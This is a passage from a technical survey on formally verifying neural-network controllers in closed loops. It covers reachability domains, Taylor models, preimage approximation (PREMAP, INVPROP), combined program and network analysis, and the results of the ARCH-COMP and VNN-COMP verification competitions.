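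A star set is more flexible than a zonotope. It has the form c + Vα, where the coefficients α must satisfy linear inequalities Cα ≤ d. If the inequalities only require each coefficient to lie between −1 and 1, the star is a zonotope. With other inequalities, it can represent the triangle or either half of a set cut at x = 0. An analysis can therefore follow both halves exactly, which may double the number of stars at each uncertain ReLU, or use the triangle and keep a single star. Either way, finding the range of a variable requires solving a linear program, which is slower than adding up a zonotope's noise terms. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) report in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* that, with the exact analysis, the tool NNV can construct the full set of inputs that cause a network to violate a property.

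Replacing every uncertain ReLU with its triangle tends to make the reachable sets too large, so *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) scores each uncertain ReLU by the area of its triangle.

### Smooth units and Taylor models

Sigmoid and tanh units are smooth, with no straight pieces. Many tools enclose them between two lines, as they do ReLUs. Verisig instead translates the network into a hybrid automaton, using a differential equation for each unit.

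The translation multiplies the unit's input by an artificial time t. For the sigmoid σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), the function g(t) = σ(tx) starts at 1/2 for every x, reaches σ(x) at t = 1, and obeys

g′ = x·g·(1 − g).

For x = 2, g rises from 0.5 to about 0.88. The tanh unit works the same way, but starts at 0 and follows g′ = x(1 − g²). In Verisig's hybrid automaton, the transition into a layer's mode uses a reset to compute the weighted sums and set every unit to its starting value. The mode then runs the layer's equations for one unit of time. After the last layer, the automaton passes the command to the plant's equations. Ivanov and colleagues analyse the combined automaton with Flow*, a reachability tool that represents sets with Taylor models.

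A Taylor model of a function f consists of a polynomial p and an error interval I such that f(x) lies in p(x) + I for every x in some domain. The polynomial can describe curved relations between variables, which zonotopes cannot. Sums, products and compositions of Taylor models are also Taylor models, with the interval widened to cover any terms above the chosen degree.

Tools such as Flow* use Picard iteration to follow a differential equation over a short time, as Shen and Chou (2026) explain in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning*. Suppose x′ = −x, the starting value x₀ is anywhere in [−1, 1], and the step lasts 0.1 seconds. Integrating the equation with x fixed at x₀ gives the polynomial x₀(1 − t). The tool then picks a trial error interval, say [−0.01, 0.01], and integrates again with the polynomial plus this interval in place of x. The result differs from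 x₀(1 − t) by at most t²/2 + 0.01t, which is at most 0.006 during the step. Since this is less than 0.01, a fixed-point argument shows that the true solution stays within 0.01 of the polynomial. If the difference had exceeded 0.01, the tool would have tried a wider interval.

Taylor polynomials are very accurate near one point, but reachability analysis needs accuracy across a whole set. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, show that this matters most near a switching threshold. They consider gates, smooth functions such as σ(x/τ) that blend two controller modes. A smaller τ gives a sharper switch. The Taylor series of a gate around a point at distance m from the threshold converges only within

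d = √(m² + π²τ²)

of that point. This distance is smallest at the threshold itself, where m = 0. For τ = 0.1 it is about 0.31 there, so no Taylor polynomial around the threshold, whatever its degree, can enclose the gate tightly for all x in [−1, 1]. The analysis has to split the set.

Xie and Alanwar instead fit Chebyshev polynomials to the whole interval. The interval width that these polynomials can handle has no such cap and grows in proportion to their degree. In closed-loop experiments, they used this version to prove some specifications that the Taylor version had left undecided. If the system's equations are already polynomial, both versions give identical results. The guarantees apply to a discrete-time model of the loop, in which a standard numerical method approximates the plant's motion. A proof about the continuous motion would also need to bound that method's error and cover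 the times between its steps.

### One control step at a time

For a plant that moves continuously, the analysis alternates between the controller and the plant. At each control step, it

1. carries the current set of states through the network to get a set of commands;
2. adds the command to the state as an extra variable that stays constant during the step;
3. follows the plant's differential equation in short substeps, comparing the set for each substep with the unsafe states;
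4. uses the set at the end of the last substep as the start of the next control step.

The safety check has to cover each entire substep, since a vehicle could hit a narrow obstacle between two control steps and be past it when the controller next reads the state. If a command takes effect one step late, as in the model of Clavière and colleagues, the analysis has to carry both the command now in force and the one that will replace it.

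### Keeping the state and the command together

The network computes the command from the state. If the analysis loses this dependence before it reaches the plant, it combines every possible command with every possible state, including pairs that never occur.

Suppose x is in [−1, 1], the command is u = −x/2, and the next state is x + u. The true next state is then x/2, which lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. If x and u are tracked as separate intervals, u is in [−0.5, 0.5] and the sum is in [−1.5, 1.5]. That range includes the case where x = 1 and u = 0.5, although the controller outputs u = −0.5 when x = 1. If x and u share a noise term ε in [−1, 1], then x = ε, u = −ε/2, and the sum is ε/2, which gives the exact range.

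The error compounds because each step starts from the previous result. After ten steps, separate intervals give a range of about [−58, 58], while the true range is about [−0.001, 0.001]. The controller brings the system to rest, but judging by the computed range, the system might diverge.

In practice, approximating the network adds error to the result. A ReLU network can compute the same command in the form ½·max(0, −x) − ½·max(0, x). With zonotope bands, the command becomes −x/2 − ε₁/8 + ε₂/8, and the next state lies in [−0.75, 0.75]. This interval is wider than the true range, but the set still shrinks by a quarter at every step, which is enough to show that the system settles down.

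Splitting the input also helps. If the analysis cuts [−1, 1] into ten equal cells and uses separate intervals in each, the combined result is [−0.6, 0.6]. But the number of cells grows quickly with the number of variables. At ten cells per variable, four variables require 10,000 cells and six require a million.

Several 2026 methods avoid the loss by describing the state and the command in the same form. Li and colleagues treat one step of a discrete-time loop as a single function, f(x, π(x)), where π is the controller and f the plant. They work backwards through this function to get linear bounds on the next state in terms of the current one. For the ReLU controller above, these bounds are exact if both lower lines have slope 1, but give [−1, 1] if both have slope 0. The choice of slopes can therefore matter as much as the choice of domain.

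Shen and Chou's tool, DiffReach, handles continuous-time plants. It represents the state by a linear Taylor model, c + Az plus an error interval, where z contains the uncertain quantities and time. CROWN normally gives each command linear lower and upper bounds with different slopes. DiffReach requires the slopes to be equal, so the command is also a linear Taylor model in z and can be substituted directly into the plant's equations.

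Shen and Chou write that earlier tools of this kind, including CROWN-Reach, pass only intervals between the controller and the plant. But the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes CROWN-Reach as combining the controller and the plant symbolically, so the difference may be smaller than Shen and Chou suggest.

DiffReach is fast enough to use while a robot plans its movements. For a system of six coupled quadrotors with 72 state variables, it computed 100 steps in 0.2 seconds. Its position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 simulated runs. The true ratio is at most 1.37, since simulations can miss extreme states. But when Shen and Chou extended their single-quadrotor runs to five times the original length, the computed reachable set became infinitely large in 42% of cases. Splitting the initial set reduced this to 24%.

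### Plants that change mode during a step

A plant can have its own modes and may switch between them while the command stays constant. Suppose a cart moves at the commanded speed on dry floor, where its position x is below 1, and at half that speed on ice, where x ≥ 1. The commanded speed is 1 metre per second, the control step lasts 1 second, and the cart starts somewhere between −0.4 and 0.8. If it starts at 0.8, it reaches the ice after 0.2 seconds and ends the step at 1.4, while if it starts at −0.4, it stays on the dry floor and ends at 0.6.

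At each substep, the analysis checks whether the set overlaps the ice. The part on the ice continues under the ice equation, and the rest under the dry-floor equation. The overlap lasts from 0.2 seconds until the end of the control step, so many substeps each add a piece to the ice set. The pieces have different amounts of time left before the next command. The analysis can follow each piece separately, or merge them and add elapsed time as a variable. The control step ends with two sets, [0.6, 1] on dry floor and [1, 1.4] on ice.

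A simpler approach leaves the set whole and allows any speed between 0.5 and 1 throughout the step. This is sound, but it gives [0.1, 1.8] instead of [0.6, 1.4].

The shape of the sets also matters when a boundary cuts through them. A flat boundary divides a star into two stars, but it usually divides a zonotope into parts that are not zonotopes, so the analysis must enlarge each part to a suitable shape.

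A cart that has just moved onto the ice still follows a command chosen for dry floor, so each set's label must include the plant's mode as well as the command or controller mode. With three controller modes and two plant modes, for example, an analysis may have to carry six sets even if it merges all those with the same label.

### What current tools can verify

ARCH-COMP is an annual "friendly competition" in which developers run their tools on shared benchmarks. Its category for neural network controllers had four entrants and 12 benchmarks in 2026. Some benchmarks ask whether the system avoids a dangerous region, and others whether it reaches a goal in time. Several include more than one controller or initial condition, which makes 23 separate problems. Sasaki and colleagues report these results:

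| Tool | Sets it uses | Verified | Falsified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | Polynomial zonotopes | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | Linear bounds for the network, Taylor models for the plant | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | Zonotopes for the network, Taylor models for the plant | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | Intervals or polytopes, with linear bounds for the network | 4 | 2 | 0 |

A polynomial zonotope allows products of noise terms, so it can have a curved outline. "Falsified" means the tool found a run that violates the specification.

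The totals are not fully comparable because the tools did not all report results for every problem, and CORA verified one of its 14 only after shrinking the initial set. The immrax results are for a slightly different system, in which the controller updates its command continuously instead of at fixed intervals. This changes the verdict on a pendulum benchmark, which the other three tools verify and immrax falsifies. Sasaki and colleagues list immrax's result on an attitude-control benchmark as falsified in a table but describe it as verified in the text.

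Between them, the tools settled 21 of the 23 problems as specified. The two exceptions were:

- **CartPole**, in which a cart balances a pole. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, so errors can accumulate over 500 control steps. CORA verified it with each side of the initial set reduced to 40% of its length.
- **Spacecraft docking**, in which the speed limit depends on the distance to the target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear specification. JuliaReach verified it with half the range of initial velocities.

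Running times vary widely. All four tools verified an adaptive cruise controller in about three seconds or less. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, CORA took 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach, which split the initial set into 1,024 cells, took 58 minutes. JuliaReach could verify the quadrotor only with an initial set whose sides were 100 times shorter.

How a controller was trained can affect verification as much as the choice of tool. One benchmark has two controllers that each drive a robot past an obstacle. Developers trained the first with ordinary reinforcement learning and the second on whole sets of states, to make it less sensitive to small changes. CORA verified the first in 412 seconds and the second in 2.3 seconds, while JuliaReach could verify only the second.

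Since 2025, the tools have mainly become faster. The benchmarks and hardware stayed the same, and the returning tools settled essentially the same problems. JuliaReach cut its time on one double-pendulum problem from 40 minutes to 14. NNV, the tool based on star sets, took part in 2025 but not in 2026. According to Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, it needed 1,400 cells and 99 seconds for the single pendulum, which CROWN-Reach verified in 0.6 seconds a year later.

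The benchmark networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Tools can analyse much larger networks in isolation, but in a loop the errors from the network and the plant feed into each other.

Only one of the 12 benchmarks, VerticalCAS, has a controller that switches between networks. VerticalCAS advises a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. It has nine ReLU networks, one for each possible previous advisory, and the active network scores the nine options for the next advisory. CORA and JuliaReach don't support this kind of switching directly, so their developers wrote special code for it. Each problem took less than half a second.

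The specification requires safety for every acceleration that the pilot might choose in response to an advisory. The tools checked only two fixed rules: always take the middle value, or always take the one that brings the aircraft closer together. They tried four initial rates of vertical movement:

| Initial rate (feet per second) | Middle acceleration | Acceleration towards the other aircraft |
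|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | Safe | Safe |
| −22.5 | Safe | Unsafe |
| −25.5 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| −28.5 | Unsafe | Unsafe |

VerticalCAS fails the specification for three of the four rates, since a single unsafe run with permitted accelerations violates it. The first rate is unresolved, because moving closer at every step isn't necessarily the worst case over the whole encounter. A different acceleration now could lead to a different advisory later.

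The benchmark also avoids the main difficulty of switching. Each problem starts from a small set of states, with a four-foot range in relative altitude and a single vertical rate. At every control step, CROWN-Reach checks that all the states in its current set lead to the same advisory, so the whole set moves to the same network. If two advisories were possible, the analysis would have to separate the states by the advisory the network gives for each.

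## When a network computes the branch condition

A network's output can decide a branch like any other program variable. In *Abstract Interpretation*, Urban (2025) shows this by writing a small network as a program. Two inputs go through assignments such as x10 = −0.31·x00 + 0.99·x01 − 0.63. Each ReLU is a line that sets a negative value to 0, and the last line returns one of two answers depending on whether the output x31 is below 30. If the inputs describe a vehicle's position and the answers are modes, the analysis must trace the condition x31 < 30 back through the assignments to determine what it implies about the position.

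A test such as x ≥ 0 splits the set of states directly. When the test is g(x) ≥ 0 and g is a network, the analysis can always discard the negative values of g, but this removes states from the mode only if the abstract domain has kept a relation between g and x. Without that relation, the analysis produces two sets with different labels that both contain every state. Labels and decision trees can't fix this, because they only preserve a separation that the test has already made.

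### Filtering the vehicle's offsets

Suppose the vehicle's controller uses mode R if g(x) ≥ 0 and mode L otherwise, where g is the small network

g(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, −x).

This function equals x, so the vehicle moves as before and misses the barrier. Mode R takes offset x to x/2 + 1, which is at least 0.8 whenever x ≥ −0.4. The analysis therefore only has to prove that mode R never runs at an offset below −0.4, without finding the true boundary at 0. The mirrored argument covers mode L.

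Interval analysis bounds each ReLU output to [0, 1], so g lies in [−1, 1]. The branch test narrows g to [0, 1] but leaves the range of x at [−1, 1]. The computed range for the next offset in mode R is therefore [0.5, 1.5], which overlaps the barrier.

The zonotope bands for the two ReLUs give g(x) = x + ε₁/4 − ε₂/4. The noise terms add at most 1/2, so g(x) can reach 0 only if x ≥ −1/2. The next offsets lie in [0.75, 1.5]. This range is much better than the interval result, but it still raises an alarm.

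The triangle bounds max(0, x) from above by (x + 1)/2 and max(0, −x) from below by both 0 and −x. Using −x gives

g(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 + x = (3x + 1)/2,

so g(x) ≥ 0 requires x ≥ −1/3. The next offsets are [5/6, 1.5], and the proof succeeds.

If the analysis keeps only one lower line −αx for max(0, −x), the condition becomes x ≥ −1/(1 + 2α). This removes nothing for α = 0 and matches the triangle relaxation for α = 1. The proof succeeds for any α of at least 0.75. DeepPoly's rule of choosing the line with the smaller area doesn't determine whether to use α = 0 or α = 1, because both give the same area when the input range is [−1, 1].

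| Bounds on each ReLU | Offsets in mode R | Next offsets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | [−1, 1] | [0.5, 1.5] | False alarm |
| Single lower line, α = 0 | [−1, 1] | [0.5, 1.5] | False alarm |
| Zonotope band | [−1/2, 1] | [0.75, 1.5] | False alarm |
| Single lower line, α = 1 | [−1/3, 1] | [5/6, 1.5] | Proof |
| Triangle | [−1/3, 1] | [5/6, 1.5] | Proof |

Even the triangle places every offset between −1/3 and 1/3 in both modes, although a real vehicle at any of these offsets uses only one. Repeating the calculation on the smaller set left by the first round shrinks this overlap. When the zonotope calculation restarts from [−1/2, 1], its bands are narrower and give x ≥ −1/3, which is enough for the proof. With the triangle, the bound moves from −1/3 to −1/7, then to −1/15, approaching 0. Repetition doesn't help intervals, because the first round removes nothing.

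### Splitting the inputs near the boundary

Intervals can still prove the vehicle safe if the analysis first cuts the initial set into cells. After a cut at 0, the signs of both ReLUs are certain in each half. On [0, 1] only mode R is possible. On [−1, 0], however, g can equal 0, so the analysis has to include mode R, and an offset of −1 in mode R leads to 0.5, inside the barrier. Halving the cell next to 0 twice more removes the alarm:

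| Cell | Range of g | Possible modes | Next offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, −0.5] | [−1, −0.5] | L | [−1.5, −1.25] |
| [−0.5, −0.25] | [−0.5, −0.25] | L | [−1.25, −1.125] |
| [−0.25, 0] | [−0.25, 0] | L and R | [−1.125, −1] and [0.875, 1] |
| [0, 1] | [0, 1] | R | [1, 1.5] |

Only the third cell needs both modes, and both are safe from there.

In this example, a cut happens to fall exactly on the boundary. A trained network might switch at 0.137, or along a curve if there are several variables. A cell that the boundary crosses contains states of both modes, and so does at least one of its halves unless the cut follows the boundary exactly. Some cells along a learned boundary therefore stay mixed, however small they get. Splitting succeeds when the mixed cells are so small that both modes are safe from every state in them.

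That requires a safety margin. Suppose the barrier covered every offset with |x| below 1. The vehicle would still be safe, because mode R, when selected, takes it to 1 or more and mode L takes it below −1. But mode R would now be unsafe from every negative offset. It would take the cell [−δ, 0] to offsets from 1 − δ/2 to 1, so the alarm would remain however small δ was.

The number of mixed cells grows quickly with the number of state variables. The boundary between two modes usually has one fewer dimension than the state space. On a grid with 100 cells per variable, a flat boundary crosses about 100 cells in two dimensions, a million in four and ten billion in six. Each mixed cell then produces two sets for the next control step, and either may overlap a boundary again.

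### Choosing among several modes by score

A network that chooses among more than two modes usually computes one score per mode, and the controller takes the mode with the largest. (In some controllers, including ACAS Xu, the smallest score wins, which reverses the inequalities.) Mode i is possible in state x exactly when

yᵢ(x) − yⱼ(x) ≥ 0 for every other mode j.

One shortcut is to compute a separate range for each score and discard any mode whose highest possible score is below another mode's lowest. This is sound but can be very imprecise. Suppose y₁ = x + 3 and y₂ = x + 2, with x in [−1, 1]. The ranges [2, 4] and [1, 3] overlap, so the analysis keeps both modes. But y₁ − y₂ is always 1, so the network never selects mode 2. Scores often rise and fall together like this because the network computes them from the same hidden layers.

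The remedy is to bound the differences between scores directly. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds a final linear layer that subtracts one score from another, then computes linear bounds for the extended network. A mode is possible only if the upper bound of each of its differences is at least 0. VerticalCAS has nine modes and therefore 36 distinct differences.

One of their examples is a network with two hidden layers of ten ReLUs that assigns a vehicle to one of four parking lots, each occupying a quarter of a 2 × 2 square. The correct region for lot 1 is the unit square with corners (0, 0) and (1, 1). Bounding the three score differences gives these conditions for the network to choose lot 1:

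- against lot 2: −12.23x₁ − x₂ + 15.18 ≥ 0;
- against lot 3: −0.01x₁ − x₂ + 1.18 ≥ 0;
- against lot 4: −1.06x₁ − x₂ + 2.24 ≥ 0.

The condition against lot 2 limits x₁ to about 1.2, and the one against lot 3 limits x₂ to about 1.2. The condition against lot 4 cuts off a corner. Before any splitting, together they enclose an area about 1.4 times that of the unit square.

### Bounding the inputs that lead to an output

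The preimage of a mode is the set of states that lead the network to choose it. A sound filter needs an over-approximation of this set. Zhang and colleagues also compute under-approximations, which contain only states in the preimage, so any cell inside one is certain to use that mode. For the vehicle, the triangle proves that every offset of at least 1/3 is in mode R.

Computing the exact preimage takes far longer than approximating it. For each of the four parking lots, an exact method took between 3,111 and 3,207 seconds, even though the network has only 20 ReLUs. PREMAP took 1.0 to 1.3 seconds to produce over-approximations that were 6 to 10% too large, each consisting of three or four polygons.

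Zhang and colleagues' tool PREMAP gets this precision by splitting the input set into pieces. It computes linear bounds on each piece and adjusts the slopes of the lines that bound each ReLU to make the enclosing polygon smaller. It then splits the piece with the largest gap between the polygon and the estimated preimage. PREMAP estimates the preimage from random samples, but the guarantee doesn't depend on the estimate, which only determines the order in which PREMAP splits the pieces.

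A cut can divide the range of one input, or it can separate the states where a ReLU is on from those where it is off. For the vehicle, a single cut at a ReLU makes both ReLUs linear on each side, so the filter becomes exact. In deeper layers, the surface where a ReLU switches is usually bent, and PREMAP must approximate it with linear bounds. Zhang and colleagues recommend cutting inputs when there are few of them and cutting at ReLUs when there are many inputs.

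Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) present PREMAP2, a faster version of PREMAP, in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*. It chooses more carefully which ReLUs to split and uses each split to tighten the bounds on other units. They report that it is at least ten times faster than PREMAP on control tasks. Unlike PREMAP, it also handles convolutional networks, the usual type for images. This matters when the mode depends on a camera image, which has far too many pixels for input splitting.

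#### Using the output condition inside the network

*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix et al., 2023) uses the output condition to tighten the bounds on every layer, including the inputs. Its algorithm, INVPROP, starts from the triangle relaxation and looks for the lowest value of a linear function of the inputs, subject to the output condition. Each bound defines a half-space that contains the preimage, and the intersection of several half-spaces encloses it.

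The vehicle shows how the condition enters the calculation. If g(x) ≥ 0, then for any multiplier γ ≥ 0,

x ≥ x − γ·g(x) ≥ x − γ(3x + 1)/2.

Setting γ = 2/3 makes the right-hand side −1/3 for every x, which is the triangle's bound. Setting γ = 0 drops the output condition and leaves only x ≥ −1. Every nonnegative multiplier gives a valid bound, so INVPROP can search for a good one by gradient ascent and stop at any time without losing soundness. It then repeats the process with the tighter bounds, just as the triangle's bound for the vehicle moves from −1/3 to −1/7.

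On the parking problem, INVPROP computed over-approximations in less than a second, and they were 4 to 8% too large. It was slightly faster and more accurate than PREMAP, but the comparison isn't quite even because PREMAP stops refining when it reaches a preset accuracy.

These percentages are also a poor guide to whether a safety proof will succeed, because they measure volume, while the proof depends on the worst state in the set. The extra 5% might be a thin strip along the boundary, or it might include the one state from which the mode would cause a collision.

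A preimage can also have a shape that no single convex set fits well. Kotha and colleagues analyse a classifier with two class scores and a third score for unfamiliar inputs. The network accepts an input if either class score exceeds the third. A controller could use this test to decide when to switch to a backup mode. A single convex enclosure from INVPROP had 4.39 times the volume of the true set. An exact solver reduced the ratio to 1.47, but took 26 minutes and still produced one convex set. With the input square cut into four, INVPROP reduced the ratio to 1.14 in 12 seconds.

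#### Working backwards from the obstacle

Preimage methods can also run the whole analysis backward. Kotha and colleagues combine the controller and plant into one function and ask which states lead into an obstacle at the next step. Repeating this for that set gives the states that lead into the obstacle two steps later, and so on. If none of these sets contains an initial state, the system avoids the obstacle for as many steps as the analysis covers.

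Kotha and colleagues tested INVPROP on a double integrator, a simple plant with a position and a velocity. Ten steps back from the obstacle, INVPROP took 18 seconds to compute a set with 1.46 times the true volume. The older tool ReBreach-LP took 43 seconds and produced a set about 4,000 times too large. They left out a newer competitor because its code became numerically unstable over ten steps.

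For a quadrotor with six state variables, ReBreach-LP enclosed the dangerous positions in a box of volume 64. Dividing the problem into 15,625 parts reduced the volume to 0.064 but increased the running time from 12 seconds to 11 minutes. INVPROP produced a box of volume 0.0000249 in under four minutes without dividing the problem.

These controllers have no modes. If they did, a backward step would need a separate preimage for each mode, containing the states where the network selects that mode and the mode's command leads into the obstacle. Both are conditions on a network's output, so the same method applies to each. The amount of computation would grow with the number of mode sequences, as it does in the forward direction.

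INVPROP is now part of the verifier α,β-CROWN. Kotha and colleagues note as a limitation that the computation needed to tighten every layer grows with the square of the network's depth, but only linearly in ordinary bound propagation. They also expect the method to work best for boxes when there are many inputs, and to struggle with more complicated shapes.

#### Preimages with statistical guarantees

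Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* that computing the preimage exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, which limits how far exact methods can scale. They instead use randomised decision trees to propose regions of inputs, and give statistical guarantees on how much of each region lies in the preimage and how much of the preimage the regions cover. These guarantees allow a small fraction of errors, so they cannot rule out a mode running in a dangerous state.

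Approximate preimages can still help before the proof begins. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) uses a similar search to find inputs where a learned safety certificate fails, and trains the certificate further on them. A formal verifier then checks the final certificate, so the proof doesn't rely on the search.

### Analysing the program and the network together

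A controller's modes often depend on both code and networks. The code prepares the network's inputs, and the network's output determines which code runs next. *Automated Safety Verification of Programs Invoking Neural Networks* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2021) connects one analyser for the code with another for the network. Crab, which analyses compiled C programs, handles the code, and either DeepSymbol or ERAN, which both build on AI2, handles the network.

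At each call to the network, Crab passes the network analyser the set of inputs that can occur at that point. The network analyser returns a set that contains every possible output, and Crab uses this set as the value of the call. Inside a loop, the two analysers repeat the exchange until the results stop changing. A smaller set of inputs leads to a smaller set of outputs, which limits the states that can reach the next call.

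Christakis and colleagues tested the combination on Racetrack, a grid game in which a vehicle must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. The program has about 400 lines of C, and at each step the network scores nine possible accelerations. They made the task harder by allowing the program to ignore the network and apply no acceleration when the vehicle is more than three cells from any obstacle. The analysis takes one starting position at a time and tries to prove that the vehicle always reaches the goal within 50 steps.

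Crab alone has to assume that the network might return any acceleration, and it could not prove even a single starting position free of crashes. The combined analysis proved that the vehicle reaches the goal from most starting positions:

| Map | Crab alone | Crab with DeepSymbol | Crab with ERAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (12 × 35) | 0 | 216 | 214 |
| Big (30 × 33) | 0 | 455 | 459 |
| Ring (45 × 50) | 0 | 499 | 485 |

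The two network analysers gave similar results even though they use different domains. Analysing a typical starting position took between 8 and 19 minutes. With DeepSymbol, the network accounted for less than a third of that time, so much of the difficulty lay in the ordinary code.

How the program analyser stores the network's possible outputs proved essential. Christakis and colleagues give the example of a network that can return only move 1 or move 7. An interval stores this as [1, 7], which adds five moves the network never returns. This was too imprecise for Racetrack, so they used a domain called Boxes, which can store several separate intervals.

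Another version of the experiment let the program apply any acceleration whose confidence exceeds 0.25. The confidences add up to 1, so at most three accelerations can qualify in any one state. But the analysis includes every acceleration whose upper bound on confidence is above 0.25, and because it bounds each confidence separately, it can include more than three. With DeepSymbol, the number of proved positions on the big map fell from 455 to 109. Part of that drop must come from the program's greater freedom, and the experiment doesn't show how much comes from the separate bounds.

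Another variant has a branch that depends on further calls to the network. Before each move, the controller simulates repeating the proposed acceleration for a few steps, and reverses the acceleration if the simulated vehicle crashes. With a moderately trained network on the small map, looking three steps ahead increased the average analysis time from 28 to 107 minutes per starting position. The analysis proved some positions that it could not prove without this check. But it failed on a few that it had proved with a one-step check, probably because the approximation error added by the longer simulation outweighed the added safety.

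*Vehicle* (2024) is a more recent project on verifying programs that combine ordinary code with neural networks.

In the Racetrack experiments, the network analyser returns a list of possible accelerations without recording which states lead to which acceleration. If a set of states allows two accelerations, the program analyser must apply both to the whole set. Intervals lose the same information in the vehicle example. The loss matters less in Racetrack because each analysis starts from a single grid position and Boxes can keep the resulting groups of states separate.

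A controller with continuous states would need the missing relation. The framework of Christakis and colleagues allows this if the program analyser's domain can express the relation. Keeping a separate polyhedron for each possible mode would preserve this relation without merging moves such as 1 and 7.

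## Other assumptions of standard abstract domains that networks break

A controller has only a handful of modes, so keeping a separate polyhedron for each would take little computation if the modes were the only branches. Each mode's network adds hundreds more, because every ReLU is also a branch. Program analysers such as Astrée work well in large part because of how engineers write control software, and trained networks lack most of the features that those analysers rely on.

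### Branches that nobody wrote

Astrée partitions only a small share of a program's conditionals, which it picks by looking for patterns in the source code. A programmer writes an if statement for a reason, which is often clear from the surrounding code. A ReLU is also a conditional, but its weights come from training, so there are no source code patterns to show whether its on and off cases are worth separating. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n activation patterns, so the analysis can't separate them all.

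The branches are also partly arbitrary. ReluSplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, rewrites a network to compute the same function with more ReLUs whose input sign is uncertain. This makes the same property harder to prove.

Branch and bound is the usual way to decide which ReLUs to separate. It lets the proof attempt guide the choice:

1. Compute a cheap bound on the output for the whole input set, for example with linear bounds.
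2. Stop if the bound proves the property, or if a search finds an input that violates it.
3. Otherwise, pick an uncertain ReLU and create two subproblems, one where it is on and one where it is off. Cutting an input's range in two also works.
4. Treat each subproblem the same way, and discard it once its bound proves the property.

Suppose a controller switches to a backup mode whenever the score

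f(x) = 0.3 + max(0, x) − ½·max(0, x + ½)

is negative, and x is in [−1, 1]. The lowest score is 0.05, at x = 0, so the backup mode never runs. The triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.075, which doesn't settle the matter. Splitting on the ReLU max(0, x + ½) does. Where it is on, the bound rises to 0.05. Where it is off, x is at most −½, the other ReLU is off too, and the score is exactly 0.3. The proof is complete without a split on max(0, x).

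If a subproblem fixes the sign of every ReLU's input, the network is linear and a linear program can decide whether the property holds. Branch and bound therefore always reaches an answer for a ReLU network, given exact arithmetic and enough time. In the worst case it still visits exponentially many subproblems, so its running time depends heavily on which ReLU it splits and how tightly it bounds the results. NeuralSAT uses clause learning, a technique from logic solvers. When a combination of on and off choices turns out to be impossible, it records the conflict and avoids repeating it elsewhere. α,β-CROWN includes the split conditions in its linear bounds.

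VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers, measures how well this works. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools on 24 main benchmarks with 3,373 problems. The best tool on each benchmark scores 100, so the highest possible total is 2,400. The table shows the four leading tools and SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but never splits:

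| Tool | Total score | ACAS Xu, solved of 186 | Certified training, solved of 60 | ReluSplitter, solved of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 186 | 38 | 120 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 186 | 33 | 120 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 186 | 16 | 94 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 183 | 20 | 108 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 92 | 11 | 52 |

SuperSimple proved 54 of the 139 ACAS Xu properties that hold, while the three leading tools proved all 139 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. When Guy Katz and colleagues introduced these properties in 2017, some took days to check and other checks never finished. The certified-training benchmark uses larger image classifiers and deliberately includes problems that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds. SuperSimple proved none of the properties in this benchmark, and α,β-CROWN proved 27.

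The scores are weaker evidence that the proofs are correct. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, but the organisers usually don't know the right answer. They count a "safe" verdict as wrong only if another tool supplies a valid counterexample. SobolBox judges a network from samples, so it cannot prove that a network is safe, yet it received credit for 115 "safe" verdicts on ACAS Xu, all of which were right. On a benchmark of vision transformers, ACT declared all 200 properties safe and received full marks because nobody found a counterexample, while α,β-CROWN could prove only 123.

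The SoundnessBench benchmark tests for this problem with counterexamples that its designers made hard to find. On its 60 problems, NeuralSAT received eight penalties, α,β-CROWN received one, and Vibecheck received none. Some penalties may be for faulty counterexamples rather than false proofs. Vibecheck's record is notable because an AI coding assistant wrote the tool over two months. Ladner and colleagues' longer-term goal is for tools to produce a proof of each "safe" verdict that a separate program could check.

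Branch and bound suits a control loop less well than a single pass through a network. A verifier answering a yes-or-no question can discard a subproblem once it has proved it, but reachability analysis must carry the states in that subproblem into the next control step. It either merges them with the states from other subproblems, which loses precision, or tracks many separate sets. One alternative is to treat one or more control steps as a single function and ask the yes-or-no question about that function.

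The competition's standard format for writing properties couldn't express a question about several networks, or about repeated use of the same one, until version 2.0 came out in 2026. Questions about a mode predictor together with the networks it selects require this capability.

### Layers in which everything depends on everything

Most variables in control software interact with only a few others. A filter's output depends on its last few inputs, and a loop counter on its limit. Astrée therefore keeps a small octagon for each group of related variables.

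The savings are large. An octagon on n variables has up to 2n² constraints, and tightening them against one another takes roughly (2n)³ operations. For 300 variables, the costs are:

| Arrangement | Constraints | Operations to tighten them |
|---|---|---|
| 75 groups of four variables | 2,400 | 38,400 |
| One octagon | 180,000 | 216 million |

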